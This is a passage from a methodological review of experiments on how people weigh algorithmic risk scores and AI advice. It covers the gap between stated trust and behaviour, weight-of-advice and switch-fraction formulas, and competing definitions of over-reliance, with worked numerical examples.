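By chance, 57% of the participants who saw the model were women, compared with 35% of those who saw the analyst. Women may have judged bias against women more harshly, so this imbalance could explain some of the difference unless the analysis adjusts for it. But it wouldn't easily explain the lower ratings for the unbiased model. The experiment is good evidence that the same mistakes can damage an algorithm's reputation more than a person's. It doesn't show that people would follow the algorithm less, because participants never used its advice to make a lending decision.

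### Reported and recorded changes

The Pennsylvania study allows a direct comparison of reports with behaviour. Participants answered questions about the algorithm halfway through the 25 cases in which they saw its score, and again at the end. In the sequential group, they said on average that they had revised 34% of their yes-or-no answers after seeing the score (eight or nine cases), but they had actually changed 10.2% (two or three cases). A few very high reports pulled up the average, but the median report was still 20%.

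Participants may have exaggerated to seem cooperative, but the concurrent group's answers suggest another explanation. These participants said they had revised 31.8% of their yes-or-no answers, although they had given only one answer per case. Presumably they counted cases in which the score changed what they were about to say. The sequential group may have counted the same way, including moments of doubt that never led to a different answer. If so, the question was ambiguous and the participants were not necessarily wrong about themselves. Either way, their reports can't replace a count of changed answers.

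The sequential group reported revising 59% of its probability estimates, and the concurrent group 36%. These reports at least differ in the right direction, since the score moved the sequential group's estimates about twice as far. But the share who said they trusted the tool barely differed, at 79.3% in the sequential group and 76.5% in the concurrent group. A researcher who asked only about trust would have concluded that the timing of the advice made no difference.

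Stated trust did predict some behaviour. Within the sequential group, participants who said they trusted the tool moved their estimates an average of 42.2% of the way to its score, while those who did not say so still moved theirs 24.7% of the way. The link is hard to interpret because participants rated the tool after using it. Someone who had followed it for 25 cases might say she trusted it in order to make sense of what she had done.

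Participants' ratings of their own performance were informative only when they had feedback. In the first 14 cases, where they learned each outcome, their perceived and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.49. In the later cases, without feedback, the correlation was −0.05. They believed they had been right 65.7% of the time but were right 57.5% of the time, and fewer of them said they lacked confidence than before. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment had also judged their own accuracy poorly. Asking people whether a risk score improved their predictions is therefore not much use if they never learn the outcomes.

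*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) reports two online experiments and a smaller think-aloud study that tested whether ratings predict performance. The researchers also examined the *proxy task*, in which participants look at an AI's explanation and predict what the AI will decide. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on a real decision task, in which participants make the decision themselves with the AI's help. Participants' ratings of trust and preference during the real task did not predict how well they performed on it either.

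The failure of the proxy task makes sense, because a person could learn to predict every answer a model gives without learning which ones are wrong. The result for ratings casts more doubt on questionnaires, since the ratings and the performance came from the same task. A designer who chose between two explanations by asking which one people trusted more could pick the one that led to worse decisions.

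### Asking professionals without asking about trust

A survey experiment can reveal an attitude without asking about it. The researcher gives everyone the same advice, randomly varies who supposedly gave it, and compares the answers. Each respondent sees only one version, which makes it harder to give the answer they think is respectable.

Kennedy and colleagues used this method in October and November 2022 to survey 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals and 29% worked in law enforcement, with some people in more than one category. About 29 people (2.8%) were judges, too few to analyse separately.

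In the first of three experiments, respondents read eight profiles from the Broward County data. They estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years, then saw advice and could revise their estimates. The other two experiments each used one hypothetical case, one about a search warrant for a robbery suspect's home and the other about the sentence for a man or woman who had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy.

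| Task | Sources of advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk of another felony | Algorithm, experienced judge, survey of 286 people | The algorithm's advice got about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's |
| Decide whether to issue a warrant | Facial recognition, eyewitness, anonymous informant | Support was about 5% higher for facial recognition and for the eyewitness than for the informant |
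| Choose a sentence, with two years recommended | Algorithm, experienced judge, prosecutors, probation officer | Sentences were further from the recommendation when it came from the algorithm or the judge than from the probation officer |

The professionals were not generally averse to algorithms, but they didn't follow them very closely. In the first experiment, 79% gave the advice less than half the weight, whatever its source. The algorithm's advantage over the judge was small and depended on the measure. When Kennedy and colleagues compared how far the final estimates were from the advice, the two sources differed by only about one point, which was not significant.

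The descriptions of the sources may explain some of these differences. The survey was of "people like yourself", which a lawyer could take to mean other lawyers, though Kennedy and colleagues mostly interpret it as public opinion. The algorithm's description referred to thousands of past records, and the judge's to ten years of experience. A respondent who gave more weight to the algorithm may have been impressed by the amount of evidence, and might have trusted a human researcher with the same records just as much.

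After each experiment, respondents explained their answers in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that professionals express scepticism about algorithms but use the advice anyway. One respondent wrote, "I didn't trust the algorithm's advice because I have no idea what it's calculating", but gave the advice slightly more weight than average. Another thought algorithms were unreliable when applied to human behaviour, but adopted the algorithm's estimates completely. A third wrote "Algorithms are good" but gave the advice no weight.

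These cases show that one person's words and actions can differ, but not how often they do. Any large sample will include some people like this, even if stated trust and behaviour are closely related overall. In the first experiment, the comments and the behaviour gave a similar ranking. Automated analysis found slightly more positive sentiment towards the algorithm than towards the judge or the survey, and respondents gave the algorithm's advice the most weight. Scepticism was clearer at the end, when Kennedy and colleagues asked for comments on the growing use of algorithms in sentencing and bail. A person can dislike that trend and still think a particular estimate is worth considering.

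Some respondents said that facial recognition could be racially biased or that they wanted more evidence, but were still likely to approve the search warrant. These answers may be consistent, since a judge can issue a search warrant on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires.

### When an algorithm and a judge disagree

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, put the human and the algorithm in direct competition. They ran two online experiments in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. The experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants, and the researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance.

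Participants read about a murder and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). An experienced judge recommended one of these outcomes and an AI trained on past cases recommended the other. The researchers randomly assigned which of them was lenient and whether the case had mitigating circumstances. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband either after regular domestic violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a defendant killed his mother, who had terminal cancer.

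Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy, but found no preference for the judge or the AI in either experiment. Mitigating circumstances made suspended sentences more common, and this effect did not depend on which sentence the judge or the AI had recommended. The researchers planned for 1,200 participants per experiment to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.10. Between two equal groups, that is a difference of one fifth of a standard deviation, so a strong general preference would probably have shown up.

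The result doesn't establish that people trusted the two sources equally. If every participant had ignored both recommendations, the average sentence would also have been the same whichever source was lenient. The same could have happened if some participants strongly preferred the judge and others the AI. A group with no recommendations wouldn't fully solve this, because two equal and opposite influences could leave the average unchanged. The researchers would need groups that saw only the judge's recommendation or only the AI's, to measure how far each one moved the sentence before putting them in conflict.

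### When a questionnaire is the right tool

Some research questions are about what people say they think, and a questionnaire can measure that directly. A court that introduces a risk score needs defendants, victims and the public to accept its decisions. Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues in which people imagined going to court for a divorce. Participants trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one and were more willing to file their case where a human would decide. Better predictions wouldn't remove this problem, and measuring how closely judges follow a score wouldn't reveal it. Questionnaires can also measure perceived fairness, provided that researchers present it as a perception. Mok and colleagues' participants gave different fairness ratings to identical predictions, so a low rating is not evidence that an algorithm treats people unequally.

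Questionnaires can also collect people's reasons for trusting or distrusting an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues' respondents wanted to know what data the algorithm used, and some doubted that any formula could predict an irrational act. The few who said they trusted it mostly gave its accuracy as the reason. A developer could respond to the first concern by publishing the data sources, though only an experiment could show whether this changed anyone's decisions. Such answers are best treated as suggestions to test, because people often can't say accurately how they reached a judgment.

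Ratings can't replace a record of what people did. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her. Suppose a magistrate would have released nine of ten defendants without the tool, and its scores support release in the same nine cases. She may give the tool the highest trust rating, although it hasn't affected any of her decisions. Her rating also doesn't show what she would do if the tool made a serious mistake.

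An experimenter who wants to measure both stated trust and behaviour has to decide when to ask about trust. Questions before or between the cases may prompt participants to think harder about the algorithm and treat later advice differently. Questions at the end can't affect the decisions, but participants may adjust their ratings to fit what they have already done. Asking at the end is usually safer when behaviour is the main outcome. If the budget allows, the experimenter can randomly assign a smaller group to answer beforehand and check whether their decisions differ.

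## Measuring how far the advice moves an answer

Researchers can calculate how much the advice changed participants' answers in several ways, which can give opposite impressions of the same experiment. They usually measure *influence* when participants estimate probabilities. For yes-or-no answers, they usually count how often the answers match the advice and how often participants change them.

### Influence

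The formula for influence, or weight of advice, is:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

With a first estimate of 30% and a score of 50%, different final estimates give these values:

| Final estimate | Influence | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.25 | Moved away from the score |
| 30% | 0 | Kept her first estimate |
| 40% | 0.5 | Moved halfway |
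| 50% | 1 | Adopted the score |
| 60% | 1.5 | Went past the score |

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates influence to how precise a person thinks the advice is compared with her own estimate. If she averages the two, weighting each by its perceived precision, the ratio of the advice's perceived precision to that of her own estimate is influence / (1 − influence). An influence of 0.5 means she considers them equally precise, and 0.25 means she considers the advice a third as precise as her own estimate. This interpretation fails for values below 0 or above 1. It also assumes she averages in this way, but someone who moves halfway toward the advice out of politeness would also have an influence of 0.5.

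The formula becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Suppose a participant starts at 48%, sees a score of 50% and ends at 54%. She has moved six points, perhaps because she reconsidered the defendant's record, and the score's measured influence is 6/2 = 3. The same six-point move from 30% would give 6/20 = 0.3. If the influence is 0.3 in nine of her cases and 3 in one, her average is 0.57, nearly double her usual value.

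Researchers therefore exclude near-ties. In the Pennsylvania study, Fogliato and colleagues dropped every case in which the first estimate was within five points of the score. The average then describes only cases in which the participant and the algorithm clearly disagreed, so researchers should report the number of exclusions alongside it. A cut-off doesn't fully remove the problem, since a participant who goes from 44% to 56% after seeing a score of 50% still has an influence of 2. Researchers could instead divide the total movement towards the advice by the total gap between first estimates and scores, which gives near-ties very little weight.

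A large influence is not necessarily a large movement. Fogliato and colleagues report both for the participants who answered before seeing the score:

| First estimate | Average gap from the score | Average size of revision | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the score | 14.1 points | 6.7 points | 44.8% |
| Above the score | 21.6 points | 7.9 points | 32.9% |

Participants closed a larger share of the gap when the score was higher than their own estimate, but changed their estimates by more points when it was lower. A researcher could accurately say that people respond more to alarming scores, based on the influence figures, or more to reassuring ones, based on the size of the revisions.

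Some studies measure only the distance between the final answer and the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains how this can give a different result from weight of advice. For example, two participants might see a score of 50% and finish at 46%, after one started at 20% and the other at 44%. Both finish four points from the score, but weight of advice is 0.87 for the first and 0.33 for the second. The researchers ran an additional experiment with weight of advice because they thought it might reveal differences between their groups that distance had hidden.

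### Agreement and switch fractions

Yes-or-no answers have no distance to cover, so researchers count them instead:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

switch fraction = first answers changed after the advice / all first answers

A stricter version of the switch fraction considers only first answers that disagreed with the advice and calculates the share that people then changed to match it.

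Fogliato and colleagues trace both measures to *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). In its first experiment, 1,994 people read information about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person on each date wanted to meet the other again. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or to be told nothing about it. The stated accuracy affected how often participants changed their answers to match the model's. The effect was smaller in the second half of the experiment, after participants had learned that the model was right for 80% of the first 20 dates.

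The agreement fraction works well in this experiment because every group saw the same dates and the same predictions. Without seeing the predictions, the groups would have matched them about equally often, so a difference in agreement must come from what they were told. This reasoning fails when the cases differ. Yin and colleagues also wanted to know how a model's observed accuracy affects people, but their first two experiments used different dates and predictions for different levels of observed accuracy, so they had to design a third experiment to make that comparison.

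Among the Pennsylvania participants who answered first, agreement with the algorithm's implied yes-or-no prediction rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. For every 1,000 answers, the changes behind that rise work out roughly as follows:

| | Final answer matched | Final answer did not match |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched | 585 | 32 |
| First answer did not match | 70 | 313 |

These participants agreed with the algorithm in about two thirds of cases, but that rate overstates their reliance on it, because most of the agreement existed before they saw the score. When they disagreed with the algorithm at first, they switched to its prediction only 18% of the time (70 out of 383). Nearly half of these switches were offset by switches away from the algorithm, so overall agreement rose by less than four percentage points.

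The average influence on the same participants' probability estimates was 37%, although agreement rose only slightly. This can happen because an estimate can move a long way without crossing the point at which the person changes her answer. Someone who lowers her estimate from 70% to 60% after seeing a score of 45% has an influence of 40%, but she will probably still predict re-arrest.

The direction of the advice mattered here too. When participants' first answers disagreed with the algorithm's implied prediction, they switched to it 49.8% of the time if it was re-arrest, but only 14.8% of the time if it was no re-arrest.

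Some switches are not responses to the advice. Participants changed their answer from no re-arrest to re-arrest 303 times, and in 47.5% of these cases the score was lower than their first estimate. A person who puts the risk at 45%, sees a score of 40% and then switches to predicting re-arrest may have reconsidered the case, but her switch still counts toward the switch fraction as if she had adopted the advice.

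### Using a control group instead of a first answer

In a concurrent design, there is no first estimate to put into the formula. Green and Chen replaced it with the average estimate of a control group that judged the same defendant without a score:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

If the control group estimates a defendant's risk at 30% on average, the score is 50%, and the group that sees the score averages 42%, the influence is 12/20 = 0.6. Comparing separate groups avoids the side effects of asking participants for a first answer.

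A group average can't show how individuals used the advice. Suppose the control group averages 30%, the score is 50% and the group that sees it averages 40%. Everyone in that group may have moved halfway, from 30% to 40%, or half may have adopted the score while the rest stayed at 30%. The influence is 0.5 in both cases. But if participants detained the defendant whenever their estimate was above 45%, no one would detain him in the first case and half would in the second.

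Comparing participants' first and final answers can separate these possibilities. Of the 271 Pennsylvania participants who gave a first answer, 17 always matched the score, 19 never revised an estimate and 29 always averaged their own estimate with the score. The other three quarters followed none of these rules consistently, so the average influence of 37% does not describe a typical person's strategy well.

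Green and Chen also calculated influence for each participant, using her own estimate instead of the average for the group that saw the score, and averaged the results over her 25 defendants. The result can reflect a participant's harshness rather than the score's influence. Suppose a participant ignores the scores and always answers 20 points above the control group's average. If the control average is 30% and the score is 50%, she answers 50% and her influence is 1, as if she had adopted the score completely. If the control average is 50% and the score is 30%, she answers 70% and her influence is −1. These errors cancel out only if she sees as many scores above the control average as below it, with gaps of similar size.

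### Green and Chen's first experiment

Green and Chen introduced this measure in their first experiment, which they ran on Mechanical Turk in June 2018 and published in 2019. Of the 601 people who finished, they kept the 554 who passed the attention checks and needed no more than three attempts at a comprehension test. They randomly assigned participants to see a risk score or not, which left 304 with the score and 250 without it.

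Each participant judged 25 defendants drawn at random from a pool of 500. For each defendant, they read a short profile and estimated the chance that the defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The model's score was rounded to the same steps. The model used the defendant's age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and any earlier failure to appear. The profiles also gave race and gender, which the model did not use. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2, calculated for each defendant as 8 cents multiplied by the Brier score of the estimate.

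| | Participants without the score | Participants with the score | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (higher is better) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, estimates converted at 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped participants, but most would have done better by copying it. Of those who saw it, 64.1% earned a lower average than the algorithm did on their 25 defendants, and 23.7% earned a higher one. The other 12.2% earned exactly the same, probably because many of them entered the score every time.

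These results are less impressive when compared with giving the same answer for everyone. The base rate in the pool was 29.8%, so always answering 30% would earn 0.79. Participants who saw the score did no better than that, and those who didn't see it barely beat the 0.75 earned by always answering 50%. The algorithm itself beat the constant 30% answer by less than 0.02. The experiment therefore shows that the score corrected some poor estimates, but it provides no evidence that people and the algorithm together were more accurate than the algorithm alone.

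When measuring influence, Green and Chen excluded 112 defendants whose score was less than five points from the control group's average. For the other 388, the average influence was 0.61, which they interpret to mean that participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment. Influence did not differ significantly between scores above and below the control average.

Of the 156 participants who described their strategy in a final survey, 79 had started from the risk score and adjusted it, 58 had formed their own view first, ten had copied the score and nine had ignored it. Those who copied it had the highest average Brier score, 0.81, and those who ignored it had the lowest, 0.77. The other two groups both averaged 0.79. The groups are small and participants chose their own strategies, but the order is what one would expect if adjustments to the risk score mostly made it worse.

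Participants also could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. Those who expressed more confidence in their predictions tended to do worse. Participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, although its average Brier score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. Ratings of its fairness were no more informative. Green and Chen see this as a problem for the common argument that judges can be trusted to recognise when a score is wrong.

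Green and Chen describe no feedback in the task. If participants never learned what happened to the defendants, the result is less surprising, because they had little chance of noticing when the algorithm happened to predict poorly on their 25 cases. Judges usually lack this information too, so the warning still applies to them. Participants were better at judging their own reliance, since those who reported more influence had generally followed the score more closely. In Pennsylvania, the correlation between reported use of the score and its measured influence was positive but weak, at 0.22.

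### Race and the direction of influence

Before the experiment, Green and Chen predicted that participants using the score would be especially likely to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. They call this pattern *disparate interactions*. It could make decisions less equal even if the score were fair, because people would respond to the score differently depending on the defendant's race.

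When the score was below the control average, they found no such difference. Influence was about 0.6 for both races, and the score lowered the average estimate by 14 points for each. When the score was above the control average, influence was greater for Black defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was above the control average | 0.68 | 0.54 |
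| Average increase in those cases | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| All estimates that were higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| All estimates that were lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

The difference in influence had a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.25, so the true difference could be large or close to zero.

Green and Chen explain the racial difference in two ways. Among defendants whose score was above the control average, the score had more influence if the defendant was Black, which they take as a direct response to race. It also had more influence if the defendant had a violent charge or more prior convictions. Black defendants in the sample had more convictions on average, so a response to convictions affects them more even if the participant pays no attention to race. The score already takes convictions into account, so a participant who sees a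 score of 40% for a man with six convictions and raises it to 50% because of them has counted them twice.

Double counting seems to explain the last two rows of the table better than a direct response to race does. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were younger, had longer records, had missed court before or faced a violent charge. Once the analysis included these facts, race was not statistically significantly related to how far estimates departed from the score.

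The evidence for unequal influence is weaker than it appears from the gap between 0.68 and 0.54. In absolute terms the difference is 1.2 points, about what would result if one participant in eight chose the next step up on the scale for a Black defendant but not for a white one. The difference was not significant when Green and Chen compared averages for each defendant (p = 0.076), but it was when they compared individual predictions (p = 0.003). The second comparison treats every prediction as independent, even though each participant made 25.

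The difference in influence was also significant only where the score was about ten points above the control average. With gaps that small, errors in the control average have a large effect, and each average came from only 12 or 13 people. Suppose the true average without a score is 40%, the score is also 40%, and showing it changes nobody's answer. If the control group happens to average 30% while those who see the score average 40%, the formula gives an influence of 1. Such errors are especially likely among defendants whose score appears to be above the control average, because a defendant is more likely to fall in that group when the control average is too low by chance. This doesn't by itself favour either race, but it makes a modest difference between them hard to trust.

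### The failure to find it in Pennsylvania

Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two ways. They first took the participants who had answered before seeing the score and compared its influence on each person's estimates for Black and white offenders. They then imitated the between-groups method by separately averaging the estimates made with the score and those made without it, for each offender who had at least three of each. In both analyses, the score's influence was about the same for both races, including when people's own estimates were lower than the score.

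The strict significance threshold may be part of the reason. Before the experiment, Fogliato and colleagues set a threshold of 0.001 for all their tests, and they report only whether each p-value was above or below it. Green and Chen's p-value of 0.02 would not have met that threshold. Fogliato and colleagues could therefore have found a difference of the original size in Pennsylvania and still reported no evidence of one, although they describe the influence as "approximately the same", which suggests that any difference was small. They do not give the figures by race, which would have shown how large it was.

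Another possible reason is that the Pennsylvania model used race, and Fogliato and colleagues told participants that it had all the information they could see. A participant who believed that race predicted re-arrest had no reason to adjust the score for it. In Green and Chen's experiment, the profile showed race but the model ignored it, so a participant with the same belief might have thought that a high score for a Black defendant was, if anything, too low. That would have been a mistake, because the model was well calibrated for both races, but it could have produced the pattern Green and Chen found. The Pennsylvania model also had more information about past crimes than participants did, which may have discouraged them from adjusting the score for a long record.

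The sequential design is a less complete explanation. Writing down a first estimate might make people respond more consistently to the score, but the second Pennsylvania analysis also included participants who saw the score immediately. However, the averages in that analysis were even noisier than Green and Chen's, because its 28,015 pairs of answers covered 3,521 offenders, or about eight per offender, and these were divided between answers with and without the score. The two experiments also differed in their defendants, the outcome and the practice participants received. Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment had learned the true outcomes of 14 cases before they saw any scores.

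The original finding could also have been due to chance, but it was not the only one of its kind. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) also found that a score raised predictions more for Black defendants. Both positive results came from the same team, so an independent repetition would be more informative than another analysis of the existing data. It should vary whether the model uses race and whether participants know this, because the explanation based on the model's use of race is the easiest to test directly.

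Even if the score influenced predictions about Black and white offenders equally, that would not make the final predictions equal. Among offenders who had no new arrest, the Pennsylvania participants who saw the score wrongly predicted re-arrest for 60.7% of Black offenders and 46.5% of white offenders. The term "disparate interactions" covers only what showing the score adds to such differences.

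### Why 0.61 and 37% can't be compared

The 0.61 figure compares group averages, while the 37% figure is an average of individual changes. These two methods can give completely different results for the same answers, so the figures don't show that the score had much more influence in Green and Chen's experiment than in Pennsylvania.

Suppose two people judge a defendant with a score of 50%. Their first estimates are 20% and 70%. After seeing the score, the first person moves to 35% and the second stays at 70%. The score's influence is 0.5 on the first person and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.25. The group average moves from 45% to 52.5%, which gives an influence of 7.5/5 = 1.5. If the first person had stayed at 20% and the second had moved to 60%, the average of the individual influences would still be 0.25, but the group figure would be −1. The two methods are sure to agree only if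 everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the score. Averaging over hundreds of defendants reduces these distortions but may not remove them.

The exclusions differ for the same reason. In this example, Fogliato and colleagues would keep both answers because each first estimate is at least 20 points from the score. Suppose the second person's first estimate had been 78%, making the group average 49%. Green and Chen would then have dropped the defendant as a near-tie, even though neither person's estimate was close to the score.

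Participants' tasks also differed between the experiments. The 37% in the Pennsylvania experiment comes only from people who had given an estimate before seeing the score, on a scale with one-point steps. Green and Chen's participants saw the score immediately and chose among 11 values, one of which always matched it exactly. They chose that value 40.8% of the time, but some would have chosen it without seeing the score, and the coarse scale makes such coincidences more common.

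An experimenter who runs sequential, concurrent and control groups on the same cases can compare her results with both studies. She can calculate individual influence from the sequential group's first and final estimates, and group influence from the concurrent and control groups' estimates. If she also applies the group formula to the sequential group, she can see how much of the difference between the two measures comes from the formulas and how much comes from asking participants for a first estimate.

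## Telling over-reliance from sound use of advice

Influence and the switch fraction measure how far people's answers moved after the advice, but not whether they should have moved. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three ways of judging that. Ten studies used a *traditional* definition, which compares the final answer with the advice. Ten used an *appropriateness* definition, which covers only cases where the person and the algorithm first disagreed. Two used a *dominance* definition, based on whether the advice helped or harmed. The same person's rate of over-reliance can be 79%, 50% or 19% depending on the formula.

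### The same 100 answers under each definition

Suppose a participant predicts whether each of 100 defendants will be re-arrested. After each answer, she sees an algorithm's yes-or-no prediction and may change her mind. She and the algorithm are both right about 44 defendants and both wrong about 20. Only she is right about 14, and only the algorithm is right about 22. Her first answers are right 58% of the time and the algorithm's predictions 66%, which is close to the accuracy of the participants and the model in the Pennsylvania study. She keeps every answer that matches the algorithm's prediction. When the two differ, she switches half the time, whether the algorithm is right or wrong.

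| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
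| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Her final accuracy is 44 + 7 + 11 = 62%, which is better than her first answers but worse than the algorithm alone.

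Under the traditional definition, over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 27/34 = 79%

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 11/66 = 17%

Neither formula needs a first answer, so researchers can use both in concurrent designs. Buçinca and colleagues' figure of 64% in the nutrition experiment is a rate of this kind. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who follows right advice or rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, so the traditional rate of appropriate reliance equals final accuracy, which is 62% in this case.

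The 79% also includes 20 cases in which the participant had chosen the wrong answer before she saw any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this a serious flaw. If a doctor would have diagnosed a cancer but drops the diagnosis because of an AI's advice, the advice has done harm. If she would have missed the cancer anyway, she has made the same final mistake for a different reason. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a first answer and leave out every case in which it matches the advice. They measure what happens in the rest with two rates:

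relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice = 11/22 = 50%

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice = 7/14 = 50%

Both measures would be 100% for someone who used the advice perfectly. Over-reliance is 100% minus relative self-reliance. The participant gave up 7 of 14 right answers for wrong advice, so over-reliance was 50%.

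Leaving out cases where the advice agrees with the person's first answer misses the harm that advice can do by confirming a mistake. A doctor who is unsure of her diagnosis might have ordered another test if the AI had not agreed with her. Neither the appropriateness definition nor any other calculation from these answers alone can detect this harm. The experimenter would need a control group that reviews its first answers without advice.

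Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance definition in 2023. It covers all the cases and labels each by whether the result was good or bad. The labels can mislead, since "beneficial over-reliance" means giving up a wrong answer for right advice, which most researchers would call good use of advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that this approach uses odds ratios instead of proportions. A simple odds ratio for the participant compares her odds of being right before the advice, 58 to 42, with her odds afterwards, 62 to 38. Her odds rose by a factor of about 1.18, so on balance the advice helped her.

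Studies can use the same name for measures with different formulas. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For the participant, that is 7/36, or 19%. Comparing rates of over-reliance from two studies requires checking which denominator each one used.

### Switching without telling good advice from bad

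A person who can recognise good advice should accept it more often than bad advice. The participant accepted 11 of the 22 right predictions that contradicted her and 7 of the 14 wrong ones, which is half in both cases and no better than expected from choosing at random. Her accuracy rose only because the algorithm was right in more of the disagreements than she was.

The two appropriateness rates make this easy to check. The share of wrong advice that a person accepts is 1 − RSR, so the gap between her acceptance of right and wrong advice is:

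RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

The gap is 0 for the participant, as it is for someone who always follows the advice (RAIR of 1, RSR of 0) or never does (RAIR of 0, RSR of 1). Reporting only one of the rates can therefore make always or never following the advice look like skill. Estimating the gap also takes many cases. With 25 cases instead of 100, the participant would face only three or four wrong predictions that contradicted a right answer, and one different choice would change her relative self-reliance by at least 25 percentage points.

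If she can't tell good advice from bad, she should follow all of it. Suppose she switches in a share s of the disagreements, whichever of them is right. Her final accuracy, in percent, is:

44 + 14(1 − s) + 22s = 58 + 8s

Her accuracy is highest, at 66%, when she always switches (s = 1), but this would also raise her over-reliance to 100% under both the traditional and the appropriateness definitions. A warning that made her switch in only a quarter of the disagreements would cut her traditional over-reliance from 79% to 69%. A researcher might report this as a success, although her accuracy would fall from 62% to 60%.

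In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published work. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the advice more. But most of their mistakes come from following wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. The participant fits this pattern, since 27 of her 38 final mistakes count as over-reliance. Researchers may also notice over-reliance more because they look for it more. Thirteen of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review measured over-reliance under that name, and eight measured under-reliance.

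Combined measures can also improve when people have not become better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested AI advice with and without written explanations, reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If advice is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow all of it a little more will raise a combined score.

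### When following wrong advice is the best choice

In risk prediction, it is often impossible to tell which predictions will turn out wrong, yet all the calculations so far treat a wrong prediction as advice that a more perceptive person would have rejected. Take 100 defendants with a calibrated score of 30%, and suppose that nothing on the screen, including the profiles, shows who among them is more likely to be re-arrested. The algorithm predicts "no" for all of them. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, "no" is the best answer in every case, and a participant who always gives it will be right about 70 defendants. She will also follow wrong advice on the other 30, so her over-reliance under the traditional definition is 100%.

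A second participant tries to be less trusting and rejects the same advice at random 30 times. On average, she catches 9 of the 30 re-arrests and wrongly predicts 21 others:

| | Always follows | Rejects 30 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 58 |
| Traditional over-reliance | 100% | 70% |
| Traditional under-reliance | 0% | 30% |

The second participant shows less over-reliance but worse judgment. Asking participants for their answers before they see the advice does not solve this problem. If the first participant had initially answered "yes" for everyone and then sensibly switched to "no", the appropriateness definition would also count 30 of her switches as incorrect AI reliance.

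Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to identify, from random errors, which follow no recognisable pattern. If all the algorithm's errors are random, people should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are and never when it is less accurate. Their measure is for tasks where a substantial share of the errors are systematic. Risk assessments make errors of both kinds. If a tool counts a clerical mistake as a missed court date, a judge with the file can catch the error. But no one could have foreseen that a reliable defendant would miss a hearing because of a car breakdown that morning.

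Some definitions of over-reliance already allow for this. Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers commonly use the term both for adopting a wrong output and for delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Only the first depends on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld, whom Guo and colleagues cite, similarly distinguish *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice proved correct, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI had the better expected performance. By the strategy-graded standard, the participant who always answered "no" made no mistakes.

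### Comparing people with an ideal user

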